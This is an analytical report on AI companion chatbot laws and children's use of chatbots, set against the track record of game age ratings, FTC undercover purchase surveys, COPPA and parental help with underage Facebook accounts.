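# Age ratings, parental controls and child protection rules as templates for AI companion products

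## Companion chatbots, their young users and four older child-protection systems

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known products built for this purpose. Their users pick or design a character to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT can do much the same. Children use both kinds of product, and US state legislatures have reacted quickly. In *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, Irvin, Bhargava and Knox count twelve states that had passed laws specifically on chatbots by July 2026.

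Much of these laws comes from older rules for other products. Game boxes have carried age ratings since 1994, websites have needed a parent's consent to collect young children's data since 2000, and app stores have sorted apps by age for well over a decade. These mechanisms have been in use long enough to examine which of them changed what children could access.

### What the law counts as a companion chatbot

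The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which became law on 13 October, contains an early and influential definition of a companion chatbot. The system must have a natural-language interface and give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". It must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing anthropomorphic (human-like) features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

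The most important word in this test is "capable", because it makes the company's marketing and intended purpose irrelevant. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all answer in human-like prose, and with memory switched on they carry details from one session into the next. Whether they meet social needs is partly a question of fact, and many people evidently find that they do. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of internet-using US adults have social interactions with assistants of this kind.

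The California Legislature excluded some products from its definition of a companion chatbot. The definition does not cover a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, technical assistance or similar work. It also leaves out video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else beyond the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user and are unlikely to stir the user's emotions. A general assistant does a great deal of office work, but it does not meet the "only" requirement because it will also talk a teenager through a breakup.

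How broadly the definition applies is open to argument. When the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might cover website chatbots with quite innocuous purposes. That seems overstated for a bot that only handles a shop's returns. It's more plausible for a shop's bot that runs on a general model and will chat about anything, since "used only for" could refer either to the operator's purpose or to what customers actually do with the bot. General assistants don't qualify for the exclusion on either reading, because their makers offer them for almost everything.

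Other states define companion chatbots differently. New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or to start conversations unprompted. California's has no such language, which is why the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls it slightly broader. Connecticut's 2026 act drops the "social needs" test and requires only human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship. Irvin and colleagues argue that definitions like these, which legislators wrote with Replika and Character.AI in mind, could also describe characters in video games. Their example is a Darth Vader character in Epic Games' *Fortnite* that used Google's Gemini to answer players who spoke to it aloud. *Fortnite* already has an age rating from the games industry, so it could be subject to both that rating system and the new chatbot laws.

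In what follows, "companion chatbot" includes a general assistant wherever it can hold this kind of relationship with a user.

### How many minors use them

The newest US figures on younger children come from Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families. It surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 and published the results on 27 October. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had ever used an AI chatbot or companion. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the same organization, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had done so.

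The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Yet the share rises by 18 or 19 points both in the two years before age 11 and in the two years after. These three figures show no sign of the jump at 13 that one would expect if the limit were holding younger children back. However, if the sample was spread evenly over the nine ages, each age had about 135 children and a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The question also covered both chatbots and companions, so a 9-year-old who once asked ChatGPT about dinosaurs would count. Some of these children may also have had a parent's permission or supervision.

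For the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 who live with their parents, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

The Star's *Three-quarters of US teens use AI companions despite risks* (2025) reports on an earlier Common Sense survey, from July 2025, in which nearly three in four US teenagers had used "AI companions" and more than half were regular users. That is apparently a larger share than told Pew a few months later that they used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a subset of chatbots, so the terms can't have meant the same thing in both surveys. Pew asked what teenagers did with a chatbot, while Common Sense asked whether they had used a type of product, so the Common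 Sense figure depends much more on how the question defined that product.

Pew's 12% to 16% looks like the better guide to companion-style use among US teenagers, though it is more than a year old and the true share has probably risen. Similarly, 12% of 5,560 middle and high school students told the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health charity, that they used AI for friendship or companionship, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17 Have Tried* (2026). The students came from 21 schools already enrolled in the foundation's programs, so they don't represent the country.

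*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey published in November 2026. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Five of the eight ages surveyed are adult ages, so these are not figures for children alone. The local news report *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) adds that the sample had 15,925 people, and that in 14 of the countries the researchers used non-probability online samples, meaning that they did not draw respondents at random from the population. The 33% suggests that companion use is common among older teenagers and young adults in many places, but it can't be converted into a rate for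 American minors.

European surveys show a similar pattern. France's privacy regulator and the insurer Groupe VYV commissioned a survey in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. It covered people aged 11 to 25, so it too included adults. Nearly half had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). In a United Kingdom sample made up only of minors, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot for any purpose, according to a 2025 finding by the charity Internet Matters cited in Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*.

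### Four older systems

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) is the US games industry's own rating body. The industry's trade association founded it in 1994, after Senate hearings on violent games. It gives each game a label such as T ("Teen") or M ("Mature", for ages 17 and over). No federal law forbids shops from selling M-rated games to children. The ESRB holds publishers to its rules by contract, and retailers enforce the age limit as store policy.

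*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* is a court ruling on who may run child protection, rather than a protection system itself. In 2005 California passed a law that would have fined shops for selling violent games to minors. The US Supreme Court struck it down under the First Amendment in 2011, and the voluntary ESRB system remained the main age limit on games. Courts apply the precedent when companies challenge newer age limits.

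The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) dates from 1998, and its implementing rule took effect in 2000. It requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or has actual knowledge of the child's age. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and state attorneys general can also sue. COPPA regulates data and sets no age limit on any product, but many services found it simpler to ban under-13s in their terms than to ask parents. The minimum age of 13 on most chatbots comes from that choice.

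Under app-store age gating, the store labels each app with an age and can refuse to install it on a child's account. Apple added age ratings to its App Store in 2009, a year after opening it. In 2015 Google Play adopted a rating questionnaire developed by the ESRB and its foreign counterparts. For years only the stores enforced these ratings, but states began to legislate in 2025. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026) describes California's law, AB 1043, which requires app stores and operating systems to send apps an age signal, meaning the user's age bracket, based on the age a parent declares. The state attorney general enforces the law.

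### Where someone can refuse

Each of these systems works at a control point, where someone can refuse or limit a child's access. The four control points are the maker, the shop or app store, the device, and the parent.

A 14-year-old who wants to play an M-rated game on disc has to get past several largely independent obstacles. The publisher has submitted the game to the ESRB and printed the rating on the box. At the shop, a cashier can ask for identification and refuse the sale. If the child gets the disc home, the console can block it if a parent has set the parental controls. The parent may also notice the box, the missing $60, or the game on the living-room television. Downloads have weakened this system somewhat because the console's online store replaces the cashier, but the child still has to get the game through a store.

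When the same 14-year-old opens a chatbot in a browser, no shop is involved, and the app store's rating doesn't apply because the child has installed nothing. Olunrewaju notes that most services set a minimum age of 13 and rely mainly on the age users declare at sign-up. The 14-year-old is already over that limit, and a 10-year-old can get past it by entering a different year of birth. Some services don't even ask for a year of birth. OpenAI, for example, opened ChatGPT to people without accounts in 2024. The device can block the site if a parent has turned on a web filter that lists it. But a free chatbot leaves no box or card charge for a parent to notice. About half of the parents in Pew's survey said their teenager used chatbots, while McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers did.

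So two of the four control points are weak in the browser case, one is missing, and the device matters only in homes where someone has configured it. The people at each point can also know less about a chatbot in advance than about a game. An ESRB rater can review a finished game before it goes on sale, but a chatbot generates new replies for each user and may produce something in the fortieth session that no reviewer saw in the first.

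Chatbot companies, however, are potentially in a much better position to protect children than game publishers ever were. A publisher loses contact with a boxed game once it leaves the warehouse, but a chatbot company handles every message the child sends. It could estimate the user's age from the conversation, ask for proof later, or change what the bot will say. California has started to legislate on that basis. The duties toward minors in its 2025 law apply only where the operator knows that the user is a minor. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes the law's successor, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

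### Access, amount of use, and harm

Whether a child can obtain or open a product (access), how much the child uses it, and whether the child is harmed are separate questions. A rule can change one without changing the others, although arguments about chatbots often conflate them. The California Legislature, for example, required break reminders at least every three hours for known minors and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Either requirement might do some good without preventing any child from using a chatbot.

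Nearly half of US 9- to 12-year-olds have tried a chatbot or companion, but EconoTimes reports that only 18% of those who had tried one used it on the day the survey asked about, or about 9% of all children that age. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* found that 36% of teenagers in the United States, 46% in Brazil and 20% in France use chatbots daily. These figures measure use and give little indication of whether anyone tried to block children's access in the first place.

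Measuring harm requires different methods. The Gallup study found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but as Gault reports, the researchers could not determine whether lonely people turn to AI or AI affects their social lives. An experiment can separate these explanations. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group had a small but statistically significant drop in loneliness relative to the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after people went back to using AI. This is good evidence about the effects of stopping for people who mostly used the assistant for practical tasks, but not about whether a 12-year-old can gain access to one.

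The sections below report measurements of children's access. An age limit must keep some children out before it can reduce use or harm, so access is the first point at which it can fail. Even if a limit does keep children out, that doesn't show that any child is better off.

Seven kinds of evidence bear on access, and they measure different parts of it:

- Undercover purchases, in which recruited teenagers try to buy a restricted product, give the share of shops that sell. They test the shop and nothing else. A child whose older brother buys the game never appears in the results.
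- Surveys count the children who report having used a product, whatever route they took. They depend on honest answers and on wording, and they undercount access, since a child who never tried the product might have had no trouble getting it.
- Studies of parental controls can measure how many parents switch them on and whether children in those homes reach less. Parents who use controls differ from other parents in many ways, which makes cause hard to establish.
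- Before-and-after studies look for a change when a rule takes effect. The better ones compare the affected group with a similar group outside the rule (a difference-in-differences design), because children's habits shift every year anyway.
- In a technical audit, researchers set up an account with a child's age and record what the app or store lets through. The result is exact for that software on that date, and leaves open how real children behave.
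- Court records contain internal company documents and sworn testimony that researchers could not otherwise get. They come from disputes, so they are a poor guide to what is typical. Rulings also determine which age limits can take effect at all.
- Tests of the chatbots themselves, with researchers posing as minors, show whether the service lets a self-described child in and what it produces afterwards. They can't show how many children have the same experience.

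## Undercover purchases of Mature-rated games

Some of the clearest evidence that an age limit changed what children could obtain comes from US game shops, where the limit was voluntary. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops, without a parent, to try to buy M-rated games. About 85% of them succeeded. When the FTC repeated the exercise in 2010 and 2012, 13% did.

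### Ratings under threat of a law

On 9 December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Herb Kohl and Byron Dorgan led a hearing on violent games. According to Sega Saturn Shiro's *Former U.S. Sen. Byron Dorgan on the Night Trap Hearing* (2026), they showed footage of *Mortal Kombat*, a gory fighting game, and *Night Trap*, which used live-action video. Mental Floss reports that Lieberman would have preferred to ban such games but recognized that the First Amendment made this difficult. He instead urged game companies to create a rating system and threatened government oversight if they didn't.

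Sega had been labeling its own games since August 1993, but its labels didn't cover games for other companies' consoles. Nintendo, Sega and other companies agreed to form a joint body only about three hours before the hearing, according to Sega Retro's *1993–94 United States Senate hearings on video games*. The ESRB opened the following September. The industry therefore had a reason to care whether Congress thought the ratings worked, and it still did when the FTC began sending teenagers into shops.

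### How a game gets its rating

The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2007) describes the ESRB's rating procedure at the time. The publisher answered a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, drugs and similar content, and sent in footage of the game's most extreme material, generally no more than 45 minutes long. Three raters watched the footage independently, without seeing the questionnaire, and each recommended a rating. The raters were adults from the New York area who worked part-time and had no ties to the games industry. They didn't have to be gamers.

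The ratings ran from EC (Early Childhood) and E (Everyone) through E10+ and T (Teen) to M (Mature) and AO (Adults Only, for 18 and over). They could come with any of more than thirty "content descriptors", such as Intense Violence or Strong Language. About 8% of games got an M, but they made up at least 15% of sales.

Raters see only what the publisher chooses to show them, which is an obvious weakness. Publishers had to send in the finished version within fifteen days of a game's release, but ESRB staff played only a small percentage of these, for about four hours each. Kimberly Thompson, a Harvard professor, played portions of many games with colleagues and found drug use, alcohol and other material that the descriptors didn't mention. The ESRB replied that descriptors were never supposed to be a complete list. It also argued that some games take fifty to a hundred hours to finish, so reviewing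 everything would require expert players instead of ordinary adults. That is a fair practical point, but it means the ratings depend heavily on publishers' honesty.

The ESRB enforces its rules with penalties. Between July 2005 and June 2006 it issued more than 100 citations and in several cases fined the company. More than 80% were for technical faults, such as a rating icon of the wrong size. Hiding content is a more serious offense, and the ESRB had recently raised the fines for it.

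These penalties only matter to a publisher that wants a rating. The ESRB can't compel anyone to apply for one, and a publisher could legally skip it, but would lose most of its customers because the companies that control distribution restrict unrated games. In 2006 most major retailers would not sell an unrated game and some would not sell an AO game, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc. and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006). Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft have imposed similar conditions on games for their consoles.

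An AO rating has therefore been close to a commercial ban. Some consumer groups suspected that this put pressure on raters to give violent games an M instead. The ESRB replied that publishers cut scenes to avoid the AO, which would mean that shops' refusal to sell AO games changes a game's content before it goes on sale.

### *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*

The FTC's complaint against Take-Two and its subsidiary Rockstar, the companies behind *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, describes how a game can receive the wrong rating. The companies submitted the PlayStation 2 version to the ESRB in September 2004 and received an M rating. They did not mention that the disc contained an unfinished sex mini-game, which the developers had disabled but not deleted. The ESRB's published rules at the time did not tell companies to disclose content that players could reach only by modifying the code.

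The PC version went on sale on 7 June 2005. Two days later an outside programmer posted "Hot Coffee", a small program that switched the mini-game on. The ESRB revoked the M rating on 20 July and the companies accepted an AO rating. Most retailers then decided not to sell the relabeled game, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The FTC reported that Take-Two put the cost of the returns at $24.5 million. In September the companies released an M-rated version without the mini-game.

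The age limits for M and AO are only one year apart, so the new label gave parents of a 14-year-old almost no new information. For the publisher, it meant that few large shops would stock the game instead of nearly all of them. This worked even though cashiers were still selling M-rated games to about four in ten of the teenagers who asked, as the surveys below show. Head office can take a game off the shelf with one decision, while an age limit depends on thousands of cashiers making the right decision every day.

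The rating procedure worked less well in this episode. The game had carried an M rating for nine months before a hobbyist's program exposed the content. A rating based on what the maker submits can only cover material that the maker knows about and discloses. The FTC tried to fix this for one publisher with a settlement that required Take-Two and Rockstar to review all of a game's content before submitting it, with penalties of up to $11,000 for each later violation.

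### What the undercover shoppers managed to buy

The FTC's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey*, an appendix to its September 2000 report to Congress, describes how the first survey worked. A contractor recruited 13- to 16-year-olds in 46 states and the District of Columbia and asked each to visit one game shop, one music shop and one movie theater. A parent drove them but stayed out of the transaction. The teenager tried to buy an M-rated game, a recording with a parental advisory label and a ticket to an R-rated film, which under-17s may see only with an adult. Afterwards the family reported whether the purchase had succeeded, whether the clerk had asked the child's age and whether the shop displayed rating information. Receipts backed up more than 80% of the visits.

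The FTC's appendix lists 321 successful game purchases in 380 attempts by teenagers, or 84.5%. Rounding explains why the FTC's text gives a success rate of 85%, a retailers' trade body gives 84%, and some press reports give a refusal rate of 16%.

If anything, the figure is a little low. The contractor first assigned shops at random, but many were too far away or had closed, so it later let the teenagers choose. Of the teenagers sent to assigned shops, 92% bought a game, compared with 82% of those who chose their own.

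The FTC ran eight of these surveys. The table gives the share of teenagers who succeeded. Where the FTC didn't publish the months of fieldwork, the first column gives the year the FTC assigns to the survey.

| Fieldwork | Published | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Music with advisory label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2000 | September 2000 | 85% | 46% | not tested | 85% |
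| 2001 | December 2001 | 78% | 48% | not tested | 90% |
| 2003 | October 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| October 2005–January 2006 (games); 2006 (others) | March 2006 (games); April 2007 (others) | 42% | about 40% | about 70% | 76% |
| 2008 | May 2008 | 20% | 35% | about half | 56% |
| 2009 | December 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| November 2010–January 2011 | April 2011 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
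| April–June 2012 | March 2013 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

Sources date these surveys differently. The FTC did most of the fieldwork behind the 42% figure in late 2005 and released the result in March 2006. In later reports, the FTC calls this the 2006 survey, and at least one trade publication dates it to 2007. The two 13% results appear in various places as 2011 and 2013.

At first, undercover shoppers succeeded in buying games as often as music and far more often than film tickets. By 2008, they succeeded less often with games than with music, film tickets or DVDs. Film tickets and DVDs also became harder for them to buy, but more slowly. Their success rate for music fell to 56% in 2008, rose to 72% the next year and was still 47% in the last survey.

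### National chains and local shops

The headline series for games is flawed because its mix of shops changed. In 2000, large chains sold to 88% of the teenagers, while smaller chains and independents sold to 77%. By the winter of 2005–06, the FTC found the reverse: national retailers sold to 35%, and local and regional ones to 63%. About a quarter of the 406 shops in that survey were local or regional.

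The later surveys seem to have left out local shops. The tables in the FTC (2008) release list eight game sellers, all national chains, and their visits add up to 253, the total number of stores given in Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. The FTC's table for 2010–11 lists six sellers, also all national, and their results average out to the published 13%. So the drop from 42% to 20% partly reflects the missing local shops. For national chains alone, the figures are roughly 88%, 35%, 20% and 13%, although the list of chains varied.

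The national chains made most of their improvement before 2006, somewhat earlier than the headline figures suggest. The 13% figure also excludes local shops, for which the FTC's last published figure was 63%. Large chains sold most games, so this omission matters less than it would in, say, a survey of tobacco sales, but a teenager refused at a chain could still try a local shop.

The clearest comparison is between M-rated games and R-rated DVDs at the same chain. The FTC reported that in 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who asked for an M-rated game, but it sold R-rated DVDs to 51%, although the age limit on both products is 17. (Zero sales in 37 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so Target may still have sold some M-rated games to teenagers.) Target had a similar gap in 2010–11, when it sold games to 8% and R-rated DVDs to 61%, as did Best Buy in 2008, at 20% and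 62%. At Walmart the gap was small.

### Why sales to teenagers fell

Target's cashiers refused every teenager who tried to buy a game, so they were evidently able to check ages, and the chain's DVD sales to teenagers need another explanation. General changes in staff training or in how old teenagers look can't explain much of the difference between games and DVDs either. Something specific to games must have made the chain treat them differently.

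FTC publicity is a weak explanation by itself, because the FTC publicized the results for films, DVDs and music in the same announcements. The FTC also concluded in December 2001 that retailers had made few changes after its first report. Publicity may have worked better once the FTC named particular chains. In the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), Toys "R" Us was the only chain well behind the others, selling to 44% of the teenagers. In the next survey it sold to 10%. Some of that large improvement could be chance, because it comes from a single chain that the FTC visited only 31 times in the later survey.

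The threat of legislation is a better explanation, since legislators were particularly interested in games. In late 2005, the year California passed its law, Senator Hillary Clinton introduced a federal bill to fine people who sold M-rated games to minors. The retailers were open about their motives. In its 2013 *FTC Survey*, the Entertainment Merchants Association, their trade body, described the first survey as a wake-up call and said that the "best argument against government regulation is effective ratings enforcement in stores". The FTC's findings were also useful in court, as the Supreme Court cited them when it struck down the California law.

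Still, a threat of legislation doesn't stop a sale unless it changes what happens at the till. The order of events gives some idea of which practical measures mattered:

- In late 2003 retailers that together sold about 85% of games promised to require buyers of M-rated games to be 17. Between the surveys on either side of this promise, the share of clerks who asked the teenager's age rose from 24% to 50%, and sales fell from 69% to 42%.
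- In November 2005 the ESRB set up a Retail Council, whose members agreed to help pay for undercover checks of their own shops twice a year. The first check took place in September 2006, too late to have caused the fall to 42%. Members refused 65% of the shoppers, about the same as national chains had in the FTC's survey the previous winter. Their refusals rose to 80% by 2008.
- By 2009 nearly all the game retailers had tills that prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification, according to the FTC.

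The promise looks like the most important step, though there was no control group and the *San Andreas* scandal broke in the middle of the same period. Audits and till prompts could plausibly account for much of the later improvement, but their effects are hard to separate because the same chains adopted both at around the same time.

Music sales support the idea that a shop needs an age rule before its cashiers can enforce one. The recording industry held that its advisory label did not mark a record as unsuitable for any particular age, and several retailers told the FTC that they had no formal policy on selling labeled music to children. Their cashiers had no age limit to enforce, and there was none for a till prompt to remind them about. Music received the same federal attention as games, but for most of the period it had the worst record of the products tested.

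In 2010 the Parents Television Council ran an independent test, sending minors aged 12 to 16 into shops in 11 states. The council campaigns against violent and sexual media, so it had a strong incentive to find a high number. The minors bought Mature-rated games in 21 of 109 visits, or 19%, while the ESRB's own checks that year found 17%, Baptist Press reported. With 109 visits, the council's result has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is compatible with the FTC's 13%. This suggests that the FTC's figure was not low because the chains had learned to spot its shoppers or because its method was too gentle.

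### If a teenager tries more than once

Each of these results describes a single attempt at a single shop, but a teenager who is refused can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 13% per attempt, a teenager who tries five times has about a 50% chance of buying the game. At the 2000 rate of 85%, two attempts would have given a 98% chance.

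Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's 50% chance of success after five attempts could be too high or too low. A teenager's apparent age, for example, stays the same from shop to shop, so a 16-year-old who looks 19 has a better chance everywhere than a 13-year-old who looks 11. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 13% of teenagers look old enough to be served every time and the rest never do. Then the success rate is still 13% after five attempts. More generally, if the chance of success varies between teenagers but stays fixed for each of them, the average after five attempts must be below 50%. Identical till prompts at every branch of a chain have a similar effect, because the cashier at a second branch will ask for the same identification that the teenager didn't have at the first.

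But teenagers can also learn which shops will sell to them. The FTC spread its visits over chains according to their market share, but teenagers have no reason to do the same. In 2010–11, Walmart sold to 20% of the FTC's shoppers and Target to 8%. At the Walmart rate, a teenager who made five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. At the 63% rate for local and regional shops in 2005–06, two attempts would give an 86% chance. Once one teenager finds a shop that will sell to them, friends can go straight there. They can also avoid shops altogether. In the FTC's survey of children in 2000, 34% said that they borrowed games.

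It's hard to say how often a determined teenager would eventually succeed, because none of the surveys followed one from shop to shop. The fall from 85% to 13% probably prevented many casual purchases by teenagers who would give up after one refusal. For those willing to spend a few weekends trying, it seems more likely to have delayed the purchase than prevented it.

### Online sales and downloads

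In 2009 the FTC also checked whether someone could buy an M-rated game on six retailers' websites with a gift card, which anyone could get for cash. All six sites displayed the M rating and accepted the purchase. Three gave an age warning and asked buyers to certify their age, although the FTC noted that nothing would have stopped a younger customer from lying. One also required credit card details, apparently for a purpose other than checking age.

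Target and GameStop were among the six. In the same year, their shops turned away about nine in ten of the FTC's undercover teenage shoppers. The rating, the game and the company's policy were the same in both places, so the refusals depended almost entirely on the cashier.

This was a small check of six websites, more like an inspection than the shop surveys, and it covered orders from retailers rather than downloads from a console's own store. The FTC appears never to have run a comparable survey of downloads, and its shop surveys seem to have ended with the one published in 2013. Sales have since moved largely to downloads, so the 13% figure applies to a way of buying games that many teenagers now rarely use.

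On consoles, account checks have mostly replaced cashiers' age checks. The store compares a game's rating with the age or limit set on the account and blocks the purchase if the two conflict. If a parent has set up a child's account correctly, this should be more reliable than a cashier, who may be too busy to ask for ID or feel awkward about it. But if the child opened the account with an adult's year of birth, the store has no basis for blocking the purchase. The child won't normally have to enter the false date again, whereas a teenager in a shop had to get past a cashier for each game.

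Entertainment companies have long understood this weakness. For its 2007 report, the FTC examined twenty official websites for M-rated games. Thirteen asked for the visitor's age, and all thirteen shut out anyone who entered an age under 17. In a music album's marketing plan that the FTC obtained for the same report, the drafter warned against stating the age requirement openly because doing so would be "inviting fans to simply enter an appropriate birth year".

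Payment is the other remaining obstacle, but a gift card bought with cash leaves no charge on a parent's card. Mobile games weakened the older arrangement further because most never went through the ESRB. In 2009, AT&T, Sprint and Verizon sold phone games without any rating information.

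## Surveys of what children used despite age limits

By 2008, national chains were refusing to sell to about four in five of the FTC's undercover shoppers who asked for an M-rated game. In the winter of 2007–08, the Pew Research Center asked American teenagers which games they liked best. About a third of those who played games named at least one that the chains had agreed not to sell to under-17s. Both findings can be true because a store's refusal blocks only one of several ways to get a game.

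### Who played M-rated games

Lenhart, Kahne and colleagues (2008) surveyed 1,102 teenagers aged 12 to 17 for the Pew report *Teens, Video Games, and Civics*. They asked the 97% who played games to name three favorites, and 32% of these players named at least one game rated M or AO. Half of the boys and 14% of the girls did so. The sample included 17-year-olds, who are old enough for M-rated games, but their inclusion can't explain much of the result, because 12- to 14-year-olds were about as likely as the older group to name such a game.

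In *Factors Correlated with Violent Video Game Use by Adolescent Boys and Girls*, Olson, Kutner and colleagues (2007) found even more M-rated play in a younger group. They surveyed 1,254 pupils aged 12 to 14 in Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Of the 1,126 who listed games they played often, 49% listed at least one M-rated game (68% of boys and 29% of girls). The survey took place a few years before Pew's, when shops still sold M-rated games to at least four in ten of the FTC's shoppers. It also covered only two states, so the results may not hold nationally.

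Parents probably supplied many of these games. In the FTC's 2000 survey, parents took part in more than four in five purchases of games for their children. If the same was true of M-rated games, cashiers who refused every child without a parent would still have blocked less than a fifth of purchases. Store policies let an adult buy an M-rated game for a 12-year-old, and the ESRB intends its label as advice for parents. In Pew's survey, 72% of parents of teenage players said they always or sometimes checked a game's rating before their child could play it, but a parent who checks the rating may still allow the game.

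A single copy can also reach several children, for example when an older brother buys the game legally and leaves it in the console, or when one boy owns it and his friends come over to play.

So refusals in shops probably moved many decisions from the child to a parent or an older sibling. That may have been the purpose of the ratings, but access changed less than the fall from 85% to 13% suggests. Neither survey can show whether M-rated play fell as shops became stricter, because neither team had asked the same questions in 2000. Both surveys also predate the shift to downloads.

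### What COPPA requires

Online services got their usual age limit from COPPA, which works quite differently from a game rating. It applies in steps:

1. The first test is whether a commercial service is directed to children under 13. The FTC looks at the subject matter, cartoon characters, music, advertising and evidence about the actual audience. Part of a service can qualify, as the FTC alleged of some YouTube channels in 2019.
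2. If the service has a general audience, COPPA applies only where the operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. A date of birth entered at sign-up can supply that knowledge, as can a parent's complaint. The law doesn't oblige a general service to ask anyone's age.
3. An operator that meets either condition must tell the parent what it collects and why, and get verifiable parental consent before collecting it. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment, a call to trained staff and a check of the parent's identity document.
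4. The parent can then review the child's data, have the operator delete it and refuse further collection. The operator must also keep the data secure and collect no more than the activity needs.

The FTC's amendments to the rule that implements the law took effect on 23 June 2025, with full compliance due by 22 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million as DOJ moves to vacate its 2019 COPPA* (2026). Operators now need a parent's separate consent to disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, which matters for any chatbot company that shares children's conversations with outside developers. The amended rule also covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, bans keeping data indefinitely and requires a written security program. Operators that don't disclose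 the data can use some easier ways to get consent, including a text message to the parent with a follow-up step.

The amendments kept the age of 13 and the actual knowledge condition, both of which Congress wrote into the statute. A general-audience service that doesn't know a user is under 13 still has no COPPA duties toward that user.

### Why general services ban under-13s

A general social network that wants to admit 11-year-olds lawfully has to build and staff a consent system, answer parents' requests and handle children's data under stricter rules than other users' data. Some parents will abandon the consent process. When parents do complete it, the child's account is awkward to use for targeted advertising. Mistakes expose the company to civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

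Alternatively, the network can ask for a date of birth and refuse anyone under 13. Some children will leave, and others will enter an earlier birth year. Those who lie cost the company nothing extra, and it can treat their data like a teenager's as long as it doesn't learn their real ages. The ban is financially better for the company than consent in almost every respect, unless children are its main market.

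boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011), in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, describe such bans as a common response to COPPA. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in 2011 that Facebook had its ban only because of the law. Companies that targeted children, such as Webkinz, Club Penguin and Neopets, instead limited what their sites could do or set up consent systems, often using a credit card.

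The actual knowledge condition also gives a company a reason not to check whether its users are children. A company that investigates and finds 50,000 ten-year-olds must delete their data or contact their parents, but it may have neither obligation if it never investigates. Finding young users may also require collecting their data, which COPPA restricts. The FTC tried to reduce this last problem in February 2026 with a policy statement that, according to PPC Land, gives age-verification technology conditional protection from COPPA enforcement.

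### Facebook accounts in 2011

To find out how families dealt with the ban, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 US parents and guardians who had a child aged 10 to 14 living with them. Harris Interactive ran the survey online from 5 to 14 July 2011. Parents with several children in that age range answered about the one closest to 12. Half of the 1,007 said their child had a Facebook account.

In the table, the number of children at each age is approximate, calculated from percentages in the paper.

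| Child's age | Children in sample | Had an account (of all children that age) | Parent knew at sign-up (of children with an account) | Parent helped (of parents who knew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 19% | 95% | 78% |
| 11 | 230 | 32% | 88% | 68% |
| 12 | 260 | 55% | 82% | 76% |
| 13 | 250 | 69% | 82% | 60% |
| 14 | 110 | 78% | 88% | 47% |

The paper is inconsistent about the denominator in the last column. Its table labels these percentages as shares of all 506 parents whose child had an account, but their average across the children with accounts is 64%, which is the figure the text gives for parents who *knew* about the account when the child opened it. The text's version seems more likely to be right, in which case parents helped to create about 63% of the accounts that belonged to 10- to 12-year-olds. If the table's label is correct, the share is about 74%.

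Parents had helped set up most of the under-age accounts they reported. Roughly a quarter of all 10- to 12-year-olds in the sample had an account set up with a parent's help, about 14% had one set up without it, and the rest had no account.

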